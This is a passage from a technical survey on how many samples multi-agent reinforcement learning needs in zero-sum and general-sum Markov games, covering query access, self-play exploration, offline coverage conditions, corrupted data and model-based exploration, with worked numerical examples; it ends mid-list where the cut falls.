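1. For every state s and every pair of actions (a, b), query the game N times.
2. Estimate P̂(s′ | s, a, b) as the share of those N samples that ended in s′.
3. Solve the estimated game with Shapley's method. Start with a value V of zero for every state. At each state, fill in a table with one entry per pair of actions, r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′), where the sum runs over the next states s′. Find the table's equilibrium with a linear program, and make its payoff the state's new value. Repeat until the values settle.

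The table in step 3 is a one-step matrix game whose entries include the discounted value of the next state. For example, suppose two players each show a coin in some state, with γ = 0.9. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, but a match leads to a state worth 4 and a mismatch to a state worth 6. The table entries are 4.6 for a match and 5.4 for a mismatch, so player 1 wants the coins to differ, although a match gives a larger immediate reward. At equilibrium, both players show heads or tails with equal probability, and the state is worth 5.

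Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learned game's equilibrium value is within ε of the real one at every state if N is about 1/((1−γ)³ε²). The total number of samples is then

S · A · B / ((1−γ)³ε²)

This sample count and those below leave out constants and logarithms. In a game with 100 states, ten actions per player and γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10. Learning them to within ε = 0.1 takes about 100,000 samples for each of the 10,000 combinations of state and actions, or a billion in total. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples.

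Sample counts from different papers are easy to misread because the papers measure value on different scales. In this report, a value is a discounted total, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ). Subramanian and colleagues multiply it by 1−γ, so an accuracy of ε here is an accuracy of α = (1−γ)ε on their scale. Written in terms of α, S·A·B/((1−γ)³ε²) becomes S·A·B/((1−γ)α²), so their factor of (1−γ)⁻¹ is the same rate as (1−γ)⁻³ here.

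Papers on fixed-horizon games use the horizon H in place of 1/(1−γ). They usually let the transitions differ from step to step, so the learner must estimate H transition tables, and the sample count contains a factor of H⁴ instead of H³.

### Why the model can be rough

This is far less data than the learner would need to estimate every transition distribution accurately. For example, if a state has 1,000 equally likely next states, the distribution estimated from 1,000 samples still has about 37% of its probability in the wrong place. Applying the robustness theorem to such errors gives a requirement of S²AB/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, which is S/(1−γ) times as many as in Zhang and colleagues' result.

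The factor of S disappears because planning uses a transition distribution only to average the values of the next states. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.016, however many states there are. In a game with very many states, the learner can need fewer samples than the S²AB entries in its table.

An argument about variance saves the factor of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a player's total reward lies between 0 and 100, so the value of the next state could have a standard deviation of up to 50. If it were that high at every step, the errors over about 100 steps would add up to 5,000/√N. But the total reward also has a standard deviation of at most 50, and its variance (at most 2,500) is roughly the sum of the variances contributed by each step. That averages to at most about 25 per step, a standard deviation of 5, so the errors add up to about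 500/√N. The N needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the numerator, so the learner needs 100 times fewer samples.

The usual inequalities for averages require the averaged values to be independent of the samples, but the solver computes the values from those same samples. Zhang and colleagues adapt a technique from single-agent theory. They alter the learned game so that play never leaves one state s after reaching it, and they give s a fixed value u. The values in the altered game don't depend on the samples taken at s, so the inequalities apply. Changing u changes every other value by at most the same amount, so a fine grid of choices for u includes one that gives the altered game almost the same values as the learned game.

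### From good values to good policies

In the version of the method that works with any solver, finding policies within ε of equilibrium takes more samples than estimating the game's value to within ε. The players take the estimated action values at each state and play the equilibrium of that one-step table. If the entries are off by ε, a player may lose around 2ε at each step to an opponent who exploits the errors, and about 1/(1−γ) steps matter. To get policies within ε of equilibrium, the learner therefore needs values accurate to about (1−γ)ε. Because the sample count grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, it scales as (1−γ)⁻⁵ instead of (1−γ)⁻³, which is 100 times as much data at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times as much at γ = 0.99.

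It would be better to use the equilibrium policies of the learned game directly, but the dead-end trick then fails, because a tiny change in u can change the solver's policies completely even though it changes the values only slightly. If player 1's two actions are worth 5.00 and 5.01, an ordinary solver always chooses the second, and if the values are swapped, it always chooses the first.

Zhang and colleagues get around this by requiring a *smooth* solver, whose policies change by at most a constant C times the change in the action values. One way to build such a solver is to add to each player's payoff a small bonus for randomising. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.01, the probability of the second action in the example goes from 73% to 27% when the numbers swap, instead of from 100% to 0%. A smooth solver's policies are within ε of equilibrium with the original sample count of S·A·B/((1−γ)³ε²).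 The sample count depends only on the logarithm of C, so the policies may still change quite sharply. The bonus pushes the policies slightly away from the learned game's equilibrium, so its weight has to be small.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether an arbitrary solver could do as well. For games with a fixed horizon, Chen and colleagues state the corresponding result, H⁴·S·A·B/ε² samples, without any smoothness condition. The fixed-horizon problem is easier if each step has its own transitions and samples. When the solver works backwards from the last step, the values from step h+1 onwards then don't depend on the samples from step h, so there is no need for a dead-end trick.

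### The price of joint actions

Zhang and colleagues found that the lower bound on the number of samples any method needs depends on when the learner finds out the rewards. If the learner samples first and sees the rewards afterwards, every method needs at least S·A·B/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, so counting is as good as possible. If it knows the rewards while sampling, the lower bound falls to S·(A+B)/((1−γ)³ε²).

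Unknown rewards require many more samples because they could be chosen after the learner has finished sampling. Suppose somebody then picks one of player 2's actions, b, and gives player 1 a large reward whenever player 2 does anything else. Player 2 will always play b, so the learner has to find player 1's best action against b, which depends on the transitions for the A pairs that contain b. A learner who knew the rewards in advance could sample just those pairs, but one who didn't has to sample all A·B pairs well, because any b might be the one chosen. The same construction with the players swapped requires B pairs, which is where the sum A+B comes from.

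With a single agent, B = 1 and the product and the sum are practically the same, so researchers studying single agents had no reason to separate the two cases. The gap also closes if the players take turns, because only one of them chooses an action in each state.

The counting method works with any number of players if a solver can handle the learned game, but then its cost grows with the product of everyone's action counts. With ten actions per player:

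| Players | Joint actions (product) | Individual actions (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 50 |

With two players, the sample counts differ by a factor of five, which may be acceptable for a model that works for any reward. With five players, they differ by a factor of 2,000. Researchers call this growth the curse of multiple agents.

Asking for equilibria that tolerate errors in the model doesn't remove the product. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes a general-sum game between a fisherman and the authorities, in which the fisherman loses the fishing licence after 100 punishments. The computed equilibrium ends with the licence revoked when one model parameter is 0.049, but involves no punishment when it is 0.051. The paper's remedy is to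 let every player plan for the worst transitions within a total variation distance σ of the estimated ones.

For m players with A₁, …, Aₘ actions, a robust equilibrium takes

S · H³ · (A₁ × … × Aₘ) · min(H, 1/σ) / ε²

samples. With H = 100 and σ = 0.1, this is a tenth of the cost of an ordinary equilibrium. Chen and colleagues explain a similar saving for a single agent by noting that worst-case planning makes the values of different states more alike, so there is less variance to average out. The saving comes with a weaker promise, though, because the policies are close to equilibrium in the worst-case game and may not be in the real one.

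### Sampling against the opponent's current policy

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, showed that the number of samples need not scale with the product of the two players' action counts when rewards are available during sampling. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, still uses query access, but it chooses its queries based on the players' current policies.

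It starts at the last step of the game and works backwards. At each step it runs K rounds, and in each round every player i does the following:

1. For each state and each of its own actions, player i draws the other players' actions at random from their current policies and queries the game once with the resulting joint action.
2. Player i adds the reward and the estimated value of the next state to a running average for its own action.
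3. Player i updates its policy so that actions with higher averages become exponentially more likely.

After K rounds, the algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each player's estimated value and passes the result back to the previous step. The final policy is a weighted mixture of the policies from all rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can play its own average policy independently.

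With two players and ten actions each, one round takes 20 queries per state, ten for each player. To improve, player 1 only needs to know how each of its ten actions does on average against player 2's current policy, which it can estimate by sampling player 2's actions from that policy. Neither player needs to know what a particular pair of actions does, and pairs that player 2 has little reason to play are rarely sampled.

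The exponential update also has low regret however the other players change their policies. As with the mixtures in the first section, low regret for everyone makes the mixture a CCE. About H³/ε² rounds are enough, which gives totals of

- H⁴·S·(A+B)/ε² samples for a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game;
- H⁴·S·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² samples for a CCE of a general-sum game with m players.

This does not contradict Foster and colleagues' hardness result for players who learn independently. Query access lets the algorithm finish step h+1 before it starts on step h, so at each state the players face a one-step game whose future values are fixed. Players who learn during ordinary play can't do this, because their policies at later steps keep changing while they learn the earlier ones.

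Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which depends on the largest action count where their upper bound depends on the sum of the action counts. In a two-player game, the sum is at most twice the largest count, so Q-FTRL is essentially optimal. With five players and ten actions each, the sum is 50 and the largest count is 10. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the number of samples needed scales with the largest count.

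Q-FTRL does not produce a reusable model. Each sample records what followed one player's action while the others used their policies from that round, and those policies depended on the rewards. If the rewards change, the other players would behave differently, so the algorithm has to start again. The lower bound for unknown rewards shows that no method can collect data that suit any later reward with only A+B samples per state. A learner also can't use the averages to compute a best response to a new opponent, since that requires knowing what happens for each pair of actions.

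A model estimated by counting transitions can be reused when the rewards change. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to handle M reward functions with the same data grows only with the logarithm of M. With ten actions per player, learning one model takes about as many samples as five runs of Q-FTRL, ignoring constants and logarithms. Counting is therefore the better choice for a designer who expects to change the rewards many times, at least with two players.

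### Learning by playing

Few real games offer query access. Normally the players start each episode from a given state and can see what happens in other states only by reaching them. A learner therefore has to explore, and in a game this includes the replies an opponent might make.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, do this with an algorithm called optimistic Nash value iteration (Nash-VI). One program controls both players during training. It keeps a counted transition model and, for every pair of actions, an upper and a lower estimate of what player 1 will earn. An episode goes as follows:

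1. Working backwards from the last step, the program computes both estimates from the model, adding a bonus to the upper one and subtracting it from the lower one. The bonus shrinks as the number of samples for that pair grows. A pair that nobody has tried keeps the extreme values, H and 0.
2. At each state, it finds a CCE of a one-step game in which player 1 tries to maximise the upper estimate and player 2 tries to minimise the lower one.
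3. The players follow this CCE for one episode, and the program adds the new transitions to its counts.

At the end, the program picks the episode in which the upper and lower estimates for the starting state were closest, and each player keeps its own part of that episode's policy.

Optimism for both players protects against the false equilibrium in the risky-move game, where the data never showed player 2 answering the risky move with b. Nash-VI would give this untried pair the highest possible payoff in player 1's estimate and the lowest possible payoff in player 2's. Player 1 would then try the risky move, player 2 would try b, and the model would learn the loss of 10 from the first attempt.

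Step 2 uses a CCE because it is fast to compute. The players use different estimates, so their one-step game is no longer zero-sum, and finding a Nash equilibrium may be intractable. The real game is still zero-sum, so the players can drop the correlation at the end.

An earlier algorithm of this type needed S times as much data because its bonus had to be large enough to cover errors in the whole distribution of next states. Liu and colleagues shrink the main bonus by a factor of √S and add a second bonus, equal to a constant c/H times the expected gap between the upper and lower estimates at the next step. Over H steps, the second bonus can multiply the gap by at most about (1 + c/H)ᴴ, which is below eᶜ for any H.

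Liu and colleagues measure regret by adding up the duality gap of the policies in every episode. After K episodes, and so T = KH steps, it is at most about √(H²·S·A·B·T), which equals √(H³·S·A·B·K). Dividing by K gives the average gap, which falls below ε once

K ≈ H³ · S · A · B / ε²

This matches the lower bound except that the lower bound has A+B in place of AB. The formula holds only for small ε, because a second term, H³S²AB/ε, is larger unless ε is below about 1/S. With 100 states, ten actions per player, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the main formula gives a billion episodes and the second term gives ten billion. Q-FTRL has no such extra term, but it needs query access.

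Model-free methods can learn from a number of samples that scales with A+B, without query access. In Nash V-learning, from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), each player keeps one value per state and one running loss for each of its own actions, and never estimates the transitions. According to Li and colleagues, this approach needs H⁵·S·(A+B)/ε² episodes. For H = 10 and ten actions each, that is 20 times as many as Nash-VI needs, but with 1,000 actions each it would be a fifth as many. Its output is also awkward to use because it is a nested mixture of old policies, and players have to keep track of the past to follow it. Chen and colleagues regard the best possible dependence on the horizon in this setting as an open problem.

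Nash-VI produces simpler policies but uses more memory. According to *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it has to store S²ABH numbers, which comes to a billion for 1,000 states, ten actions per player and H = 10. The same paper presents a model-free algorithm that needs as few samples as Nash-VI.

Liu and colleagues also give a version for unknown rewards, called VI-Zero. It sets all rewards to zero during exploration, so only the bonuses guide the two players, who work together to reach the parts of the game where the model is most uncertain. Afterwards, any solver can use the learned transitions with any of N reward functions. VI-Zero needs H⁴·S·A·B·log(N)/ε² episodes. Liu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of H²·S·A·B/ε² episodes for any method that explores without seeing the rewards, so the factor A·B is unavoidable here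 too.

### Sampling a game from the posterior

Nash-VI requires both players to cooperate during training because they must draw their actions from a shared distribution. Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, analysed an algorithm that one player can run alone, even if the opponent is doing something else.

The player starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible games. At the start of each episode, the player

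1. draws one game at random from the current distribution,
2. solves it for an equilibrium, with a linear program at each state and step, and
3. plays its own half of that equilibrium for the whole episode.

After the episode, the player updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, using the states, both players' actions and the rewards. The player needs no exploration bonuses, because its draws from the distribution vary a lot between episodes while it is unsure about the game, and this variation makes it explore.

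This works because, given everything observed so far, the drawn game and the real game have the same probability distribution, so their equilibrium values are equal on average. In the drawn game, player 1's policy earns at least the equilibrium value whatever the opponent does. If player 1 earns less than that in the real game, the two games must differ somewhere along the path that play took. Player 1 has just collected data there, so the same mistake becomes less likely in later episodes.

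Yueh and colleagues prove that, with rewards between −1 and 1, player 1's expected regret over K episodes is at most

37 · H · S · √(A·B·K·H · log(S·A·B·K·H))

whatever algorithm player 2 uses. The expectation averages over the games that the prior allows, so it is a weaker guarantee for a particular game that the prior makes unlikely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is √S times larger than the one for Nash-VI.

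The two bounds also measure different things. Yueh and colleagues compare what player 1 earns with the equilibrium value, whereas Liu and colleagues compare each player's policy with a best response. In matching pennies, if player 1 always shows heads and player 2 flips a fair coin, player 1 averages 0, the equilibrium value. Player 1's regret is therefore zero, even though player 2 could win every round by showing tails. Low regret in this sense means that player 1 did well enough against the opponent it met, not that its policy is hard to exploit.

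Yueh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small pursuit game. Two players move on a 3×3 grid whose edges wrap around, and each move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time. The reward is the distance between the players, which player 1 tries to increase and player 2 to reduce, and an episode lasts ten steps. Player 1 always used posterior sampling. Averaged over 50 runs, its regret was highest against an opponent that knew the game and played the true equilibrium. It was lowest against fictitious play, in which the opponent estimates the game by counting and best-responds to player 1's average past behaviour. When both players used posterior sampling, the regret stayed close to zero. This is weak evidence of how well either had learned the game, because player 2's regret is the negative of player 1's, so two equally bad players would also have regret near zero.

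In the experiments, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, as the theory predicts, but the bound is far too loose to explain results on this scale. The game has 81 states and four actions per player. No player can lose more than 2H per episode, and the bound drops below that limit only after about 12 billion episodes.

The bound is loose partly because it covers any game with 81 states, while the test used a prior with much more structure. The prior took into account that neither player's movement depends on the other's action. The learner therefore had to estimate only 36 transition distributions for each player, one for every position and direction, instead of one for each of the 1,296 combinations of state and joint action. When the players affect each other only through the rewards, the learner can model every joint action without sampling them all.

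## Fixed data: why covering the equilibrium is not enough

Nash-VI and posterior sampling collect their own data, so a learner that is unsure about a move can try it. Often the learner can't do this and must find good policies from a fixed set of recordings, which is called offline learning. In the risky-move game, recordings that never included player 2's punishing reply led to a false equilibrium. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out exactly what the recordings must contain.

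### Pessimism for one agent

A single agent can learn from fixed data by being pessimistic, which means subtracting a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty when the estimate rests on fewer examples. Suppose option A averaged 0.70 over 1,000 trials and option B averaged 0.90 over 4 trials. With a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.40, so the agent picks A.

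Write L(π) for the penalised estimate of a policy π. If the penalties are large enough, L(π) is never above the true value V(π). The agent picks the policy π̂ with the highest L, so

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) = V(π*) − (shortfall of the estimate for π*)

where π* is the best policy. The shortfall is small if the data contain plenty of examples of what π* does. The agent doesn't need to know how good the other policies are, because any policy that it wrongly rejects is no better than π*. Researchers call this condition single-policy coverage. The data cover a policy if every state and action that the policy can reach at a given step also has some probability of appearing in the data at that step.

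In a zero-sum game, data that cover only the equilibrium are not enough. Player 1's equilibrium policy is good because of what it guarantees against every reply, including replies that player 2 doesn't make at equilibrium.

### Two games that the data cannot tell apart

Cui and Du use two one-step games to prove that covering the equilibrium is not enough. Player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂ to maximize the payoff, and player 2 chooses b₁ or b₂ to minimize it.

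| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in the low game, 1 in the high game | 0.75 |

In the low game, b₁ is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, and player 1's best reply to b₁ is a₁, so the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), with value 0.25. In the high game, a₂ is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply to a₂ is b₂, so the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), with value 0.75.

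The recordings contain (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂) equally often and never (a₂, b₁). They cover the equilibrium of both games and look the same whichever game produced them. The learner must therefore choose its policies without knowing which game it is in. Let p be the probability that its policy for player 1 plays a₂, and q the probability that its policy for player 2 plays b₂.

In the low game, an opponent facing this player 2 can play a₁ and get 0.25(1 − q) + 0.5q = (1 + q)/4. An opponent facing this player 1 can play b₁ and hold the payoff to 0.25(1 − p) = (1 − p)/4. The duality gap is at least the difference between these payoffs, so

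gap in the low game ≥ (1 + q)/4 − (1 − p)/4 = (p + q)/4

In the high game, the first opponent can play a₂ and get (1 − q) + 0.75q = 1 − q/4. The second can play b₂ and hold the payoff to 0.5(1 − p) + 0.75p = 1/2 + p/4. So

gap in the high game ≥ 1/2 − (p + q)/4

The two bounds add up to 1/2, so the gap is at least 0.25 in at least one of the games. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it would never include (a₂, b₁). If the learner has both players choose each action with probability 1/2, the gap is exactly 0.25 in each game, so these games can't give a lower bound above 0.25.

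Anyone who judged the moves by their average payoffs would repeat the risky-move mistake in the low game by choosing a₂. In the recordings, a₂ always earns 0.75 and a₁ averages 0.375, but b₁ would cut a₂'s payoff to zero.

### Three kinds of coverage

Cui and Du distinguish three conditions on the data:

- Single-policy coverage: the data cover the equilibrium pair (μ*, ν*), where μ* is player 1's policy and ν* is player 2's.
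- Unilateral coverage: the data cover (μ, ν*) and (μ*, ν) for every policy μ of player 1 and every policy ν of player 2.
- Uniform coverage: the data include every state and every pair of actions at every step.

In a one-step game with ten actions per player and an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, covering the equilibrium requires data on 1 pair of actions, unilateral coverage requires 19, and covering every pair requires 100. The 19 pairs are the equilibrium's row and column in the payoff table. If the equilibrium uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors, all three conditions require the whole table. In longer games, a deviation can also lead to states that equilibrium play never visits, and unilateral coverage then requires data on how the other player's equilibrium policy continues from those states.

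The two games show that unilateral coverage can't be weakened even slightly, since the data lack just one deviation from each equilibrium, the pair (a₂, b₁) in both games. Cui and Du extend the example to any number of actions by adding bad ones for both players, and to any horizon by setting the reward to zero at the other steps. The example also works when the players take turns.

This is a worst-case statement. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) point out in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* that a clearly bad deviation needs far fewer examples than the equilibrium. In their 3×3 game, player 1 earns 0.5 at equilibrium, 0.25 after deviating, and 0.75 if player 2 deviates. Suppose half of the data show the equilibrium pair and each deviation makes up 0.1%. To reach an accuracy of 0.01, the general bound for unilateral coverage requires about 10 million samples,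 ignoring constants and logarithms, while their own bound requires about 20,000. About a thousand of these are enough to rule out the deviations, which still have to appear in the data, and the rest are needed to measure the equilibrium payoff precisely.

### Pessimism for both players

Cui and Du also show that unilateral coverage is sufficient. Their algorithm, pessimistic Nash value iteration (PNVI), works on games with horizon H and rewards between 0 and 1:

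1. The learner estimates the rewards and transition probabilities by counting, using a separate part of the data for each step of the game.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes a low and a high estimate for every state and pair of actions. The low one subtracts a penalty of about H/√n and the high one adds it, where n is how often the pair appears in that state. Low estimates can't fall below 0, and high estimates can't exceed the number of steps left.
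3. At each state, it solves the table of low estimates for an equilibrium and passes the resulting value back to the previous step. It does the same with the high estimates, separately.
4. Player 1 keeps its half of the low solution, and player 2 keeps its half of the high solution.

Nash-VI also keeps two estimates, but player 1 uses the high one so that it tries uncertain moves and learns from them. In PNVI, player 1 uses the low estimate because it cannot correct a mistake later. Player 2 wants low payoffs, so its cautious estimate is the high one.

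In the example, with enough recordings for the penalties to vanish, player 1 assumes that (a₂, b₁) pays 0 and chooses a₁, while player 2 assumes that it pays 1 and chooses b₂. In both games, these choices guarantee that player 1 gets at least 0.25 and player 2 concedes at most 0.75. But the duality gap is 0.5 in both, twice what it would be if both players mixed their actions half and half. Pessimism gives valid guarantees here, but they are weak because the data don't show what (a₂, b₁) pays.

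With unilateral coverage the guarantees become tight. Let μ and ν be the pair that solves the low estimates, let L be its estimated value, and let V* be the real equilibrium value. Three facts are enough:

- μ earns at least L against any opponent in the real game, because the estimates err on the low side.
- According to the low estimates, playing μ* against ν earns at most L, because μ is a best response to ν there.
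- In the real game, μ* earns at least V* against ν, as it does against any opponent.

So V* − L is at most the difference between the real value and the low estimate of the same pair, (μ*, ν). That difference is at most twice the total penalty along the pair's path. Nobody knows in advance which ν the solver will return, so the penalties must be small wherever play can go when player 1 follows μ* and player 2 does anything. The same argument applies with the players' roles swapped, and the two arguments together require exactly unilateral coverage.

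The error depends on how thinly the data cover the deviations. Cui and Du define C* as the largest ratio between how often a unilateral deviation reaches some state and pair of actions and how often the data do. If a deviation reaches a situation in half of all episodes and the data contain it in 1% of them, C* is at least 50. With S states, A and B actions and n recorded episodes, the duality gap of PNVI is at most about

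√(C* · S · A · B · H⁵ / n)

ignoring constants and logarithms. A refined version replaces H⁵ with H³ once n exceeds about C*·S·A·B·H⁴. It uses part of the data for a rough estimate of the values and the rest to correct it, with penalties that depend on the variance of the next state's value.

Under uniform coverage, the refined version needs about H³/(d·ε²) episodes for a gap of ε, where d is the probability of the rarest combination in the data. With 100 states, ten actions per player, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and evenly spread data, that is about a billion episodes, the same as Nash-VI's main term. When the players take turns, the factor A·B disappears from the bound for unilateral coverage. In both cases, no method can improve on the refined version by more than logarithmic factors.

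### The model-based version

Cui and Du left open whether the factor A·B was necessary in games with simultaneous moves. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* that it is not. Their simpler algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, handles games that run forever with a discount factor γ.

The algorithm builds one estimated game from all the data, without splitting them. Pairs that never appear get a reward of zero and an equal chance of every next state. It then runs Shapley's method twice, once for each player. Player 1's run starts from zero and subtracts a penalty at every sweep, while player 2's run starts from the maximum, 1/(1−γ), and adds a penalty at every sweep. The penalty is roughly the standard deviation of the next state's estimated value divided by √n, and it can't exceed 1/(1−γ). Each player takes its strategy from its own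 run. The sweeps converge quickly, and about 220 are enough for a billion samples at γ = 0.9.

VI-LCB-Game finds policies from which neither player is more than ε short of the equilibrium value with about

C · S · (A + B) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

recorded transitions. Here C is a version of C* that caps how often a deviation counts as reaching any one combination, at 1/(S(A+B)) of the time. Yan and colleagues also prove that, for some games and datasets, no method can do with fewer, up to logarithms.

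The sum A+B is consistent with the product A·B that a counted model needed in the previous section, because C depends on which joint actions the data cover. With 100 states, ten actions per player, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, there are 10,000 combinations of state and joint action. If the data are spread evenly over all of them, C can be as high as 5 and the formula gives a billion transitions, the same as with query access. If the equilibrium doesn't randomise and the data are spread evenly over its cross in every state, C is below 1 and about 200 million transitions are enough. In that case, the data don't need to include the joint actions outside the cross.

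*Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) independently replaced A·B with A+B in the bound by penalising whole policies instead of single entries. Suppose both players mix evenly over ten actions and each of the 100 pairs appears 100 times. Penalising each entry by 1/√n gives the mixture a penalty of 0.1, but the errors in the entries partly cancel, so 0.01 is enough. The bound is a factor of H worse than the best possible one.

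### General-sum games

The main contribution of Cui and Du's second paper is to games with many players and any rewards. Two cautious solutions are no longer enough, because one player's loss isn't another's gain. For every joint policy the learner instead computes a score:

score(π) = Σᵢ [ high estimate of player i's best response to π₋ᵢ − low estimate of player i's value under π ]

The score is an upper bound on NashConv, and the learner picks the policy with the lowest score. The bound on the learner's error grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of the number of joint actions. Unilateral coverage is therefore sufficient here too. The computation is harder, since the learner may have to score every joint policy.

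When a game has several equilibria, the data need to cover the deviations from only one of them. But the score depends on how well the data cover an equilibrium's deviations, not on how high its payoffs are. At the one-lane bridge, data that cover the deviations from the equilibrium where the first car goes will lead the learner to that equilibrium, even if the other one has higher payoffs.

It is also hard to tell in advance whether a dataset is good enough. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) calls unilateral coverage circular, since checking it requires knowing the equilibrium the learner is trying to find. That is a fair objection to using coverage as a test before learning, but after learning, a pessimistic learner has an upper bound on its own NashConv, from the score or from the difference between the high and low values. In the two-game example,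 that difference stays at 0.5 however much data arrives, which is a correct sign that the data are missing something.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids the circularity by requiring the data to cover deviations from a known reference policy. Each player receives a penalty for moving away from the reference, proportional to 1/η, which replaces the penalties for uncertainty. The probability of an action is its reference probability times exp(η × its estimated value), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose all actions are equally good, but the model overestimates the value of one that the reference plays 1% of the time by 1. Its probability rises to 2.7% at η = 1 and to 99.6% at η = 10. The method is therefore safe only with a strong penalty, meaning a small η, and its error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially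 with η and the number of players.

Chen and Zhang's error for a Nash equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for earlier methods. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for zero-sum games with many steps, under the ordinary unilateral condition. Both papers measure the gap in the game with the regularization penalty included, not in the original game. With the penalty, a small error in the values moves the policies slightly and adds only about its square to the gap. An opponent who is not subject to the penalty may still be able to exploit the resulting policies.

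### Corrupted data

If the data contain only a few examples of an important deviation, a few false records can badly mislead the learner. Suppose (a₂, b₁) makes up 1% of the recordings in the low game. An attacker who can rewrite 1% of the recordings can change the payoff in all of these from 0 to 1, and the learner's data then match the high game.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who rewrite a fraction c of the data in games whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. For any learner, there is a game and an attack that leave a gap of order H·d·c with probability at least 1/4, however much data there is. Under unilateral coverage, if the attacker can change only rewards and next states, the paper's algorithm has an error from corruption of about H²·d·c, a factor of H above this limit. If the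 attacker can also change the recorded states and actions, and so destroy the coverage, the error grows with √c instead of c, and at c = 1%, √c is ten times as large as c.

The paper also points out that, unless coverage is uniform, the learner has to know the corruption level c. If it doesn't, any method that succeeds on clean data can fail badly on corrupted data, even when c is tiny.

### What to record

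Recordings of two strong players are a natural source of data, but they may not show how to punish a strange move. Strong chess players rarely attack recklessly with the queen early in the game, because they know how an opponent would punish it. Their games therefore contain few examples of the punishment, and a model trained on them may overrate the attack. This is the same gap as in the two-game example.

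Recording random play isn't a practical remedy. With ten actions per step, a random player follows a given ten-step line of best replies on average once in 10 billion games. Unilateral coverage requires games in which one player acts oddly while the other responds well. Matching a strong player against many weak or eccentric opponents produces such games, and the data must include games with the strong player on each side.

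Data on some of these deviations may be dangerous to collect. At the bridge, covering the deviations from "first car goes, second waits" requires a record of both cars going and crashing. Without that record, a cautious learner can't rule out that the second driver would gain by going.

Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested offline methods on a two-player bargaining game that is too large for full coverage. They recorded up to 2,000 games, played either at random or by a mixture of five equilibrium policies. Their method, COffeE-PSRO, trains several neural networks to predict the game and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. It adds strategies one at a time, penalising those that lead into uncertain situations and favouring those against which the opponent's possible replies are predictable.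 This approximates a search for unilateral coverage. The table compares COffeE-PSRO with an earlier method that trusts the learned model, and with a variant of the earlier method that mixes its solution with an imitation of the recorded play. The figures are the average gain from deviating in the real game, so lower is better.

| Recordings | Trusting the model | With imitation | COffeE-PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
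| 500 random games | 5.09 | 3.85 | 4.23 |
| 2,000 random games | 3.28 | 2.83 | 1.66 |
| 500 equilibrium games | 2.38 | 2.82 | 2.02 |
| 2,000 equilibrium games | 1.40 | 1.92 | 0.88 |

Every method did better with recordings of equilibrium play than with recordings of random play, so strong play is still worth recording. Imitating the recorded play helped with the random games. It hurt with the equilibrium games because a mixture of several equilibria need not be an equilibrium, as at the one-lane bridge.

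Too much caution can also lead to worse strategies. On 1,000 random games, the gain from deviating rose from 2.12 to 3.75 when COffeE-PSRO's uncertainty penalty was increased by half, even though stronger penalties generally made the model's predictions more accurate for the strategies the algorithm found. With a heavy penalty, the learner stays with strategies that the data cover well and misses better ones.

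## Driving: optimistic exploration and traffic equilibria

Positions and speeds in traffic vary continuously, so a car almost never meets exactly the same state twice. A learner therefore can't build a driving model by counting transitions and has to generalise from the situations in its data to similar ones. The model's predictions may be badly wrong for situations unlike any in the data, such as when a human driver reacts to an unusually aggressive merge.

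In *Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* (Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, 2022), the cars test the model's uncertain predictions, and the model improves after every episode. A later group trained a model once on recorded traffic, froze it, and searched inside it for tense interactions that are rare in the recordings.

### A model with error bars

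The algorithm of Sessa and colleagues is H-MARL, short for "hallucinated multi-agent reinforcement learning". It handles general-sum Markov games with N players, a horizon of H steps, and continuous states and actions. The players know their own rewards. They don't know the function f that produces the next state:

sₕ₊₁ = f(sₕ, **a**ₕ) + noise

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

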